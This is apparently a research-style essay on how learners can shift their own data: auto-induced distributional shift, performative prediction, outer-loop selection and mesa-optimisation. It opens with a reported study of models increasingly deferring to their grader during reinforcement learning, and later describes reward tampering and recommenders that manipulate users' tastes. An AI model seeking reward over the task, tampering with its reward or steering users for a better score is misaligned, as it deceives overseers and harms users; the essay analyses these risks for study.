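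To check whether later checkpoints simply absorb artificial documents better, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to write double quotes. They compared pairs of authorities that included the grader with pairs that didn't. Over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader during training. When neither authority was the grader, the results stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so a general increase in deference to the documents can't explain most of the rise. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

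These results are good evidence that reward-seeking increased during that run. They don't test the prediction about variety, because the checkpoints differ in how much training they had. A direct test would keep the amount of training the same and vary the number of environments.

The increase may not occur in every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment during a course on AI safety. It used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. One attempt on one other model can't show whether Olmo 3 had too little of this training, had the wrong kind, or lacks something particular to o3 that the effect depends on.

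## Learners that change their own data

A learner that can affect its data can raise its average score either by performing better on the data as they are or by changing them so that a good score is easier to reach. People may describe either as optimising over the training distribution, and the score alone often doesn't show which one happened.

Suppose a news site has 100 daily readers and scores its recommender on how often it correctly predicts a reader's click. The recommender is right 90% of the time for 50 readers and 60% of the time for the other 50, whose tastes are more varied.

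| What changes | Readers | Correct predictions per day | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| A better model predicts the varied readers 70% of the time | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Half of the varied readers leave | 75 | 60 | 80% |
| The varied readers' tastes narrow, and the old model predicts them 70% of the time | 100 | 80 | 80% |

Accuracy can rise to 80% because the model improves, because some readers leave, or because readers' tastes narrow. The site's engineers intended only the first. Counting readers would show whether some had left, but it wouldn't detect narrower tastes, because they produce exactly the same figures as a better model.

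### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a change in a learner's input data caused by its own behaviour. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is later used on snowy roads, there is a distributional shift, but it is not auto-induced, because the predictor did not cause the snow.

Statisticians call a change in which inputs arrive, $P(x)$, covariate shift, and a change in how the same inputs respond, $P(y\mid x)$, concept shift. On the news site, covariate shift occurs when readers leave, and concept shift occurs when their tastes narrow. Krueger and colleagues give a realistic mechanism for each. Inflammatory articles may cause covariate shift by attracting readers with extreme views and putting off moderate ones, which would improve the recommender's measured performance. Fake stories may cause concept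 shift, because people who have seen one tend to find it more believable afterwards, so showing it once may raise their interest in similar stories.

ADS can also be desirable. When a collision alarm works, drivers brake and the predicted crash doesn't happen, so the alarm has changed its own data as its designers hoped. But if they scored it on whether the predicted crashes occurred, its score would fall. A shift can also be harmful without improving the score. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthmatic patients because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Doctors who relied on the prediction and cut back the treatment would hurt the patients and make the prediction wrong.

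The troublesome cases are therefore those where an unwanted shift improves the score, because training could then favour it.

### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. The news site can illustrate all of these, with driving away the varied readers as the behaviour:

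| Recommender | Present? | Revealed? | Pursued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readers are equally easy to predict | No | – | – |
| Some readers are harder to predict, and training uses only the accuracy of each prediction as it is made | Yes | No, it stays hidden | No |
| An outer loop also copies whichever recommenders score best after a month, but the networks are too small to learn which articles drive readers away | Yes | Yes | No |
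| The same outer loop works with large enough networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A learner that doesn't pursue a revealed incentive may behave just like one from which the incentive is hidden. Suppose neither of two small recommenders, one with an outer loop and one without, drives readers away on purpose. If the engineers then give both a larger network, the one with the outer loop may start doing so, but the other won't. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance, so good behaviour is weak evidence that the incentive is hidden. They therefore built very simple test environments, in which a learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive if it were revealed.

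Machine learning engineers often hide incentives from the systems they train, although they seldom describe it that way. For example, a classifier would score better if it memorised the test set, so engineers keep the test set out of training.

Hiding an incentive doesn't rule out the behaviour it would encourage. A recommender may still drive readers away by accident, for example by showing everyone whatever is most popular. Hiding the incentive also doesn't give the recommender an incentive to keep its readers or preserve their tastes. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this lack of incentive to an explicit goal of preserving people's preferences, because good arguments and new evidence should be able to change those preferences.

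### How this differs from reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies a related problem, in which an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. The agent may alter the reward function. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. The agent may instead corrupt the reward function's input. For example, a cleaning robot could cover the camera that checks for dirt.

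A recommender can drive away readers with varied tastes without tampering with its click log or scoring code. Real people made the clicks, and the program counted them correctly. Securing the log and the code would prevent tampering, such as editing the log, but it would not stop those readers from leaving.

Tampering and ADS overlap when people supply both the data and the reward. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If the intended task is to serve useful content, they would count this as tampering, because the likes are the reward signal. It would also be ADS, because the same users would then respond differently to the same posts.

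### Performative prediction

Work on ADS began in 2018, and Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented an early version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. Around the same time, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues were developing a mathematical theory of predictions that affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) starts from examples such as a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

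Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern among economists to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still be accurate. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it produces.

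Perdomo and colleagues extended the question to models that make many predictions. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises once someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on those data:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on one example $z$. There are two natural candidates for the best model. A stable point is best on the data that it induces, and an optimum has the lowest performative risk of all:

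$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],\qquad \theta_{\text{opt}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The stable point is defined by a search over $\theta$ that holds the data fixed, while the search for the optimum lets the data change with each candidate $\theta$. Retraining means repeatedly fitting a new model to the data that the last one induced, then deploying it. If this process converges, the result is a stable point.

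### A less accurate prediction with a lower loss

Suppose a model makes a single prediction $w$ between 0 and 1, and the outcomes that follow have mean 0 and variance $1-0.5w$. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is the variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the mean:

$$\mathrm{PR}(w)=1-0.5w+w^2.$$

| Prediction $w$ | Variance of outcomes | Squared distance from the mean | Performative risk |
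|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The outcomes average 0 whatever the model predicts, so retraining moves to $w=0$ in one step and stays there, with a risk of 1. The risk is lowest at $w=0.25$, where it is 0.9375. The mean is still 0, so 0.25 is a worse prediction, and its risk is lower only because predicting it makes the outcomes easier to predict.

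Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model into its loss on current data and the change in its loss when the data change in response to the model. They call reducing the first part learning and reducing the second steering. Moving from 0 to 0.25 is worse for learning because it raises the loss on current data from 1 to 1.0625, but steering then lowers the loss by 0.125.

The data collected at $w=0$ don't show this gain, and on those data 0.25 looks worse. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to predict 0.25 is present but hidden from retraining. A procedure that deploys several values and keeps the one with the lowest resulting loss would reveal it, since even $w=0.1$ lowers the risk to 0.96. Meta-learning matters here because some outer loops make such comparisons.

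The two lines of work judge that gain differently. Performative prediction defines the best model as the one with the lowest risk, however it achieves it. Krueger and colleagues ask whether the designers wanted the learner to improve in that way, and they ask this about any learner, not only those that make predictions.

The optimal forecast is usually inaccurate, even when accurate ones exist. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. Retraining raises the forecast from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and it settles at 75%, which is accurate. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the true chance is then only 77%. Forecasting 83% instead of 75% makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the expected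 squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied scoring rules, such as squared error and log-loss, that reward honest forecasts when the forecasts don't influence the outcome. They showed that when forecasts do have influence, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate unless it is at an extreme. One can design a scoring rule that makes the inaccuracy arbitrarily small for questions with two possible outcomes, but no rule can guarantee this for questions with three or more.

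One example is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and three forecasts would be accurate once published: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, 10% and 90% have the same expected loss of 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, under which the bank probably survives. Under the example's formula for how readers react, forecasting a run with certainty scores even better, because it makes the run about 95% likely and lowers the expected loss to 0.054.

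*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives an extreme case of this worry, noting that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one. It also describes how steering could arise without anyone training for it. A model might search over possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Or it might learn from historical data, which it could not influence, and then generalise badly when deployed where it does have influence.

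### Where retraining ends up

Most of the theory concerns stable points, because optima are much harder to find. An engineer can check a stable point by refitting the model to the data it induces and seeing whether anything changes, but checking an optimum requires knowing how every other model would do on the data that model would induce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Results about optima also need much stricter conditions, such as assumptions that make the performative risk convex, with a single valley (*Statistical Inference under Performativity*, 2026).

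That is mildly reassuring, since retraining has no tendency to optimize for gains from steering. But retraining may not converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss is smooth and curved enough and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. In the coin example, each round shrinks the remaining error to a fifth of its previous size. A stable point is not necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a point to an echo chamber, where nothing the model observes contradicts it, though a better model may exist.

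Retraining may never settle if outcomes change abruptly with the prediction. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half, and 1 otherwise. Then no single prediction is stable. A model that predicts 0 gets outcomes of 1, so retraining switches it to predicting 1, which brings outcomes of 0, and the cycle repeats. Abrupt reactions occur in practice. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and students just below it graduate noticeably more often than those just above.

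Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way round this by allowing a mixture of models. They used no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent is one when the loss is convex. They proved that a random choice among the models such an algorithm has produced gives an approximately stable mixture, however the population responds, and that the mixture gets closer to stable as the algorithm runs. In the example above, a stable mixture switches between predictions just above and just below one half. The outcomes are then 0 and 1 equally often, and no fixed prediction would have done much better on them.

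In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studied models whose influence is smooth but very strong. One of his examples is a platform that shows videos more prominently if it predicts a long watch time. Suppose a video's intrinsic quality accounts for one minute of watching and each predicted minute adds two more. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining then predicts 1, 3, 7 and so on without limit. Hardt showed that a penalty on large predictions can stop this growth. With a penalty of 4 times the squared prediction, the predictions settle at a third of a minute, and those for a video of twice the quality settle at two thirds. Retraining thus recovers the videos' relative quality, although the platform's own influence was stronger.

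The actual watch times are five times as long as these predictions, so the method recovers a ranking but not an accurate forecast. Even the ranking depends on the platform having the same influence on every video. If another video had a quality of 1.2 but each predicted minute added only one minute to its watch time, its prediction would settle at 0.3, ranking it below the first video even though it is better.

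### Outside changes and limited data

Real data also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data at time $t$ as a mixture,

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-a_t)\,D(\theta)+a_t\,P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is a source that the model can't affect and $a_t$ is its share. In the variance example, suppose that 40% of outcomes come from an outside source with mean 0 and variance 1. The optimum moves from 0.25 to 0.15, and the gain from steering falls from 0.0625 to 0.0225.

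An outside source also helps retraining settle at a stable point, because less of the data reacts to the model. But if the source keeps changing, the stable point moves and retraining has to keep adjusting. Lee and Zrnic simulated both cases using a credit-scoring dataset of 30,000 people, in which some applicants adjusted their finances to suit the model. A larger share of outside data kept retraining closer to the stable point when the source was fixed, but farther from it when the source changed at random each round.

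A second complication is that engineers usually see only a sample of the people their model affects. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model trained on a sample that reacts to its predictions will do on the wider population. In the worst case, the sample's reactions confirm the predictions and the population's reactions refute them. For example, a routing app's test users in San Francisco might trust it and behave as predicted, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area avoid the routes it recommends.

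Their bounds on the resulting error contain a term that grows with the share of people in the sample whose data change, because a sample the model has changed is less informative about people outside it. Collecting more data doesn't remove this term unless that share also shrinks towards zero.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the bounds with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 of whom had data that changed within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the gap between the model's loss on the sample and on the population was at most 0.30, of which 0.29 came from the changes and 0.01 from the limited sample size. This bound is loose, since a coin-flip guess has a log-loss of 0.69. The example is also only an illustration, because the records don't include any predictions that could have caused the changes.

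Learning is easier if the engineers know what kind of reaction to expect. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) considers classifiers whose predictions shift the chance of each outcome by a known linear rule. It shows how to use data collected before deployment to estimate a classifier's performative risk, which is its expected loss on the data that results from deploying it. Any family of classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable under such a shift, but learning is impossible if the reaction can be arbitrary.

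A classifier trained in this way also learns to steer the outcomes it predicts. In one of their examples, a prognosis affects the patient's health. Suppose a pessimistic prognosis causes stress that raises the chance of a disease progressing from $p$ to $0.8p+0.2$, while an optimistic one has no effect. A patient with a 45% chance of progression will probably recover, so an ordinary classifier gives an optimistic prognosis and is wrong 45% of the time. A pessimistic prognosis would raise the chance of progression to 56% and be wrong only 44% of the time. The classifier with the lowest performative risk therefore gives this patient a pessimistic prognosis.

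## Why an outer loop can favour changing the data

Engineers can deliberately train a classifier to steer outcomes, by including its influence on the data in the loss. An outer loop can produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it. The argument for this comes mainly from Krueger and colleagues and has five premises:

1. The learner's outputs affect data that it will meet later.
2. Some of these effects raise its later scores.
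3. The inner loop gives no credit for them.
4. The outer loop compares learners by scores that include them.
5. The outer loop's selection is strong enough to overcome the inner loop's pull.

If all five conditions hold, learners that shift their data become more common, even though nobody has changed the performance metric. Many systems fail at least one condition.

### From outputs to later scores

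The first premise is false for much of machine learning. An image classifier's outputs, for example, can't change the photographs it trains on. The premise holds when a system keeps learning from people who react to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as common wherever predictions concern people.

The second premise is less obvious, because influence can also make predictions wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a program whose prediction of the fastest route becomes wrong when drivers believe it and congest the road. But the argument only requires that some effects raise the score, and there is reason to expect this. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that the usual scoring rules give better expected scores when outcomes are more predictable. Even a perfect forecaster has an average log-loss of 0.69 on events with a 50% chance, compared with 0.33 on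 events with a 10% chance. The route program could therefore gain accuracy by sending drivers around a junction where delays are erratic.

The inner loop misses such gains because it treats the data as given. In the earlier example with a single prediction $w$, the performative risk was $1-0.5w+w^2$, so its slope is

$$2w-0.5.$$

The $2w$ comes from the loss on the present data, and the $-0.5$ comes from how the data respond to the prediction. At $w=0.1$ the full slope is −0.3, so a higher prediction would lower the risk. Gradient descent on the present data uses only the +0.2 and moves the prediction back towards 0.

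The essay *Partial Agency* makes a similar point about a neural network that answers a series of questions. Suppose a slightly less accurate answer to one question could make a later question easier. The loss on the first question weakens whatever part of the network produced that answer. The gain on the later question strengthens the parts that answered it, which needn't include the part that made it easier.

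The part of the network that manipulates the data might, by chance, also be the part that gives the easy answer, and then the manipulation does get credit. *Partial Agency* considers this fragile, because other parts may be just as able to give the easy answer and will share the credit without sharing the loss. If the manipulating part loses 1 unit and the manipulation brings in 5, but ten parts share the gain equally, the manipulating part gets back only 0.5. This reasoning is informal, and Krueger and colleagues found a short-sighted algorithm that sometimes broke the third premise without an outer loop. The premise also fails for ordinary reinforcement learning with a discount factor well above zero, because the inner loop credits actions for later rewards and so can learn to shift the data by itself.

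*The Credit Assignment Problem* calls evolution a relatively dumb algorithm for assigning credit, and population-based training (PBT) is similarly crude because it copies whole learners. A recommender that drove away difficult readers last week has an easier audience this week, so it scores better and PBT is more likely to copy it.

However, the fourth premise fails if the learners share their data. Suppose 40 recommenders take turns serving the same readers, and one gives up 1 point of its own accuracy to make the readers more predictable, which raises the accuracy of all 40 by 4 points. It ends up 1 point behind the others, so the outer loop selects against it. If each recommender had its own readers, the same behaviour would put it 3 points ahead. Krueger and colleagues gave each learner its own copy of the environment, which is common in simulations but less common on real websites.

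### How strong the selection has to be

In an earlier example, a habit spread through 40 learners in about seven rounds of PBT, assuming gradient descent left it unchanged. But between rounds, gradient descent will usually weaken a habit that worsens performance at the current step. The inner loop may also take thousands of steps for each outer step, so it isn't obvious that selection would spread the habit faster than gradient descent removes it.

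The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, separates the two effects. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies it to AI systems. In one common form, it gives the change in the average of a trait $z$ as

$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(f,z)+\langle f\,\Delta z\rangle.$$

Here $f$ is the number of copies a learner leaves, divided by the average number, and $\Delta z$ is the change in the trait between a learner and its copies. The first term is the change due to selection. In PBT, the second term comes mostly from the inner loop.

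Let $z$ be 1 for learners with the habit and 0 for the rest. Suppose that 4 of the 40 learners have the habit, that it puts all 4 in the top eight, and that a copy of each top learner replaces one of the bottom eight. Selection then doubles the number of learners with the habit to eight, which raises their share from 10% to 20%. Gradient descent then removes the habit from some of them.

| Carriers that lose the habit between rounds | Effect of selection | Effect of the inner loop | Share with the habit after one round |
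|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10 points | 0 | 20% |
| 25% | +10 points | −5 points | 15% |
| 50% | +10 points | −10 points | 10% |
| 75% | +10 points | −15 points | 5% |

A rare habit therefore spreads only if gradient descent removes it from fewer than half of its carriers between rounds. Even then, it may not reach every learner. If gradient descent removes it from 25% of carriers per round, the habit settles at 24 of the 40 learners, because selection raises the number of carriers from 24 to 32 each round and gradient descent then removes eight.

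Most habits would have a weaker effect on the score. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the habit adds half a standard deviation. While the habit is rare, a carrier has a 37% chance of being in the top fifth and a 9% chance of being in the bottom fifth. It therefore leaves about 1.28 copies on average instead of 2, so the habit can survive a loss of only about 22% per round.

The interval matters for the same reason. If gradient descent removes the habit from 1% of carriers every 100 steps, it removes it from 18% of them over an interval of 2,000 steps and from 63% over 10,000. Both the strong habit and the weak one would spread with the shorter interval and die out with the longer one. An interval can also be too short for a slow effect on the data to change the score, although a learner that survives several rounds may still benefit later.

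These figures depend on invented rates of loss, which nobody can measure in a real system in advance. They still show why a general appeal to selection isn't enough. The outcome also depends heavily on PBT copying weights, because a method that only tries out settings can favour the habit only by selecting settings that make it more likely.

The third and fifth premises are compatible, even though the habit loses in one and wins in the other, because selection can act at two levels at once. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) models how groups use resources and splits the selection term into selection between groups and selection within them. A network is like a group in this respect. Selection within a network may favour the parts that don't bear the burden of the manipulation over the part that does, while selection between networks favours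 those that contain the manipulation over those that lack it.

Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance metric is an incomplete specification, because it defines the goal, but how a system reaches that goal depends partly on the learning algorithm.

### Four designs

| Design | What lasts until a later score | What could favour shifting the data | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
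| MAML, with tasks reset each time | The starting weights | Nothing beyond the current task | No, if the reset is complete |
| Memory carried across episodes in one environment | The memory and the environment | Total reward over the episodes | Yes, in a more direct form |
| PBT on a live data stream | Weights, settings and changes to the data | Repeated copying of high scorers | Yes, if learners have separate data |
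| Settings tuned by people | Settings, and sometimes weights and users | Engineers' choices between runs | Possibly, but selection is weak |

When MAML is used with a complete reset between tasks, a learner's effects on its surroundings end with the task. The starting policy may still gain within a task by collecting informative experience before the inner step, which designers usually want.

Memory-based designs differ because their inner loop has no objective of its own for the outer loop to overcome. The outer loop trains the rule that updates the memory and scores it on the total reward. Suppose a recommender serves the same simulated reader for ten sessions and training counts the clicks in all of them. If narrowing the reader's tastes in the first session leads to more clicks in the other nine, training directly rewards the narrowing. If the program resets the reader before each session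 and keeps only the memory, the recommender can benefit from what it has learned about the reader but not from having changed them.

PBT on a live data stream meets the premises most fully. Imagine that engineers train 100 programs to collect stamps, and reward each program every day for that day's stamps. Gradient descent updates the programs every 10 days. Every 50 days, the outer loop replaces the 50 worst programs with copies of the 50 best. An ordinary collector gets 10 stamps a day. Another program spends part of each day writing to new dealers, which leaves it time to collect only 9 stamps, but replies to earlier letters bring in 3 more. Skipping the letters one day doesn't change how many replies arrive that day, so the program would get 1 more stamp that day, and gradient descent therefore discourages the letters. Over 50 days, though, the letter-writer collects about 600 stamps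 and the ordinary collector 500, so the outer loop copies the letter-writer.

People can act as the outer loop too. The engineers might instead run 16 collectors with different settings, keep whichever has the most stamps after 50 days, and use its settings for the next project. Picking the best of 16 runs is enough to favour a habit that appears in one run in sixteen, but not to find one that almost never appears. If the engineers keep only the settings, the habit returns only if those settings make it more likely, perhaps because the learning rate is so low that gradient descent rarely removes it. If they continue from the winner's weights, they are running a slow form of PBT.

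Engineers can also investigate why a collector did well and reject it if they object to the reason, which PBT can't do. This safeguard works only if they can see the cause, and narrower preferences would often be hard to see. It is an open question how often human tuning is strong enough to matter.

Selection can continue even when nobody compares the runs. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists both PBT and economic competition as pressures that could produce steering. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats bankruptcy as a slow outer loss that constrains the faster learning inside a firm. A firm might survive because its recommender made customers more predictable, even if none of its engineers knew this.

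### Selection and intention

None of these cases requires a learner that aims to change its data. In one of Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the whole policy is a single number, which sets the probability of choosing one of two actions. One action lowers the present reward and raises the next one. The outer loop, PBT, could make that action common just by copying the learners that happened to score well, even though a single number cannot represent a goal or a model of the future.

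In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) studied a different possibility, that training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A mesa-optimiser's internal objective, called the mesa-objective, may differ from the training objective, because training only selects for good results on the training data.

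A meta-learning outer loop sits above the process that trains the model, while mesa-optimisation happens inside the trained model. Either can occur without the other. As long as letters bring in stamps, a stamp collector that writes them out of habit scores as well as one that has worked out why they bring in stamps. The one that has worked it out would have an advantage if the dealers stopped answering letters and had to be telephoned.

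Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour mesa-optimisers. In their simple model, training divides a fixed amount of optimisation among $N$ situations that each need a different policy. Suppose the total is 1,000 bits, where each bit halves the set of possibilities, and building a network that can do 10 bits of its own search in each situation uses 200 of them. Each situation then gets $1000/N$ bits without search and $800/N+10$ with it. Search is worse with 10 situations (90 bits against 100), equal with 20, and better with 100 (18 against 10). The model assumes that building search takes the same number of bits however many situations there are, so it suggests that more variety favours search but doesn't give a threshold for real systems.

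To show that a recommender is a mesa-optimiser, researchers would need to find a representation of the alternatives and their expected results inside the network, and show that altering it changes the choice. Evidence that the recommender drives readers away isn't enough. Researchers could also change the environment so that the old behaviour no longer shifts the audience but a new one does. A recommender that had only learned a habit would keep the old behaviour at first, while one that searched with a good model of the readers could switch at once.

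*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a comparable standard for a narrower claim. It counts a model as planning a later word only if an internal feature encodes that word and suppressing the feature changes the words leading up to it. Even meeting this standard would not show that the model has a long-term goal. *Partial Agency* points out that a mesa-optimiser need not manipulate its data, because its objective may be short-sighted or it may have no opportunity to do so.

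### Is next-token prediction short-sighted?

Language models train by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a transformer, this seemingly myopic objective can still reward computation that helps with later predictions, because attention lets later positions use the values computed at earlier ones.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wrote out the training signal. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, the gradient for the shared weights is

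$$\sum_{i\le j}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with $i<j$ reward computations at one position that reduce the loss at a later one. A model might therefore compute something useless for the next token because it will help later (pre-caching). Alternatively, the features that best predict the next token may also happen to help later (breadcrumbs).

To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained "myopic" transformers, with the $i<j$ terms removed. On an artificial task that required ten earlier calculations at once, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. On ordinary text, a small model with the GPT-2 architecture had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. This small gap favours breadcrumbs, but pre-caching mattered more in larger models, which had up to 2.8 billion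 parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, 2.53 against 3.29. The texts differed, but part of the difference probably comes from the method. Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the weights that read from earlier positions, whereas Rofin and colleagues describe blocking that signal too. In Google's larger Gemma 2 model, Rofin and colleagues found that the features most useful for predicting several tokens ahead tended to be less associated with pre-caching. Much of the apparent looking ahead may therefore be a by-product of predicting the next token. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models can prepare for later tokens when the task requires it.

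*How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes preparing to predict later tokens from making those tokens easier to predict. A toy example in its comments shows why ordinary pretraining rewards only the first. In the example, "yes" is always followed by another "yes", while the word after "no" is hard to predict. If a model could fill the text with "yes", the text would be easier to predict. But during training, the second prediction follows the real first word, whatever the model predicted. Predicting "yes" too often therefore raises the loss on the first word without lowering the loss on the second.

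The experiments on pre-caching also used fixed text, so they give no evidence of an incentive to change future training data. Such an incentive could arise only if the model's own outputs became training data. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* identifies this as the case where its reasoning partly fails. Even then, a model trained on its own text would have no incentive to make that text easier to predict unless some process credited it for the later gain, or selected between models that had each shaped their own data.

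## Two small experiments on short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues tested the argument on learners with only one or two adjustable numbers. They call the experiments unit tests, after the short checks that programmers run on a single piece of code. In both experiments, a learner can accept a worse result now to get a better one at the next step, but the inner loop does not reward the later gain. A learner fails if it makes this trade and passes if it doesn't. The researchers ran the same learners with and without an outer loop, using the same performance metric.

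### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In the prediction test, the learner has no inputs. At each step it predicts two numbers, $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, and then sees the two targets, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both targets come from bell curves with mean 0. The second always has a variance of 1, but the variance of the first depends on a hidden state $s$, which is either 0 or 1:

$$y_1\sim\mathcal N(0,\,s\sigma^2),\qquad y_2\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad s_{t+1}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat y_2>0.5\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

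If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target will be exactly 0 at the next step. (The paper's introduction swaps the two targets, but its formal definition has them this way round.)

The best predictions for the present step are always 0 and 0. If the learner predicts 0 for the first target and $b$ for the second, the expected sum of its squared errors is

$$s\sigma^2+1+b^2.$$

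Predicting 0 for both targets keeps the state at 1, so the loss is $\sigma^2+1$. Predicting just above 0.5 for the second target keeps the state at 0, and the loss is about 1.25. The higher prediction adds about 0.25 to the loss at every step and removes $\sigma^2$ from it at every step after the first. It lowers the total loss in the long run if $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25.

| Variance $\sigma^2$ | Loss per step, predicting 0 | Loss per step, predicting just above 0.5 |
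|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The inner loop is stochastic gradient descent on the present loss. If the loss is the mean over the two targets, each step moves $\hat y_2$ a fraction $\alpha$ (the learning rate) of the way towards the latest $y_2$. The values of $y_2$ average 0, so the prediction drifts towards 0 wherever it starts.

Anyone rebuilding the test has to be careful with the learning rate. The paper gives it as 0.001 where it defines the test, but reports results for initial rates between 0.01 and 1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The difference matters because the targets are noisy. At a rate of 0.01, the prediction varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so it almost never reaches 0.5 by chance. At a rate of 1, the prediction equals the last target and is above 0.5 in 31% of steps. A few high predictions are therefore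 not evidence of an incentive, and the results have to be compared with those of plain learners at the same learning rates.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for a player whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In the second unit test, the other player is the learner itself one step earlier. These are the rewards:

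| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 1/2 at the present step and loses 1 at the next. The learner can't see its previous move. Its policy is one number $\theta$, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability $p$ of defecting. $\theta$ starts at a value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a fair coin flip sets the "previous move" for the first step.

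With a fixed $p$, the learner cooperated at the previous step with probability $1-p$, which adds $1-p$ to its expected reward. Cooperating now costs $\tfrac12(1-p)$, and every reward includes a constant $-\tfrac12$. The long-run average is

$$(1-p)-\tfrac12(1-p)-\tfrac12=-\frac p2.$$

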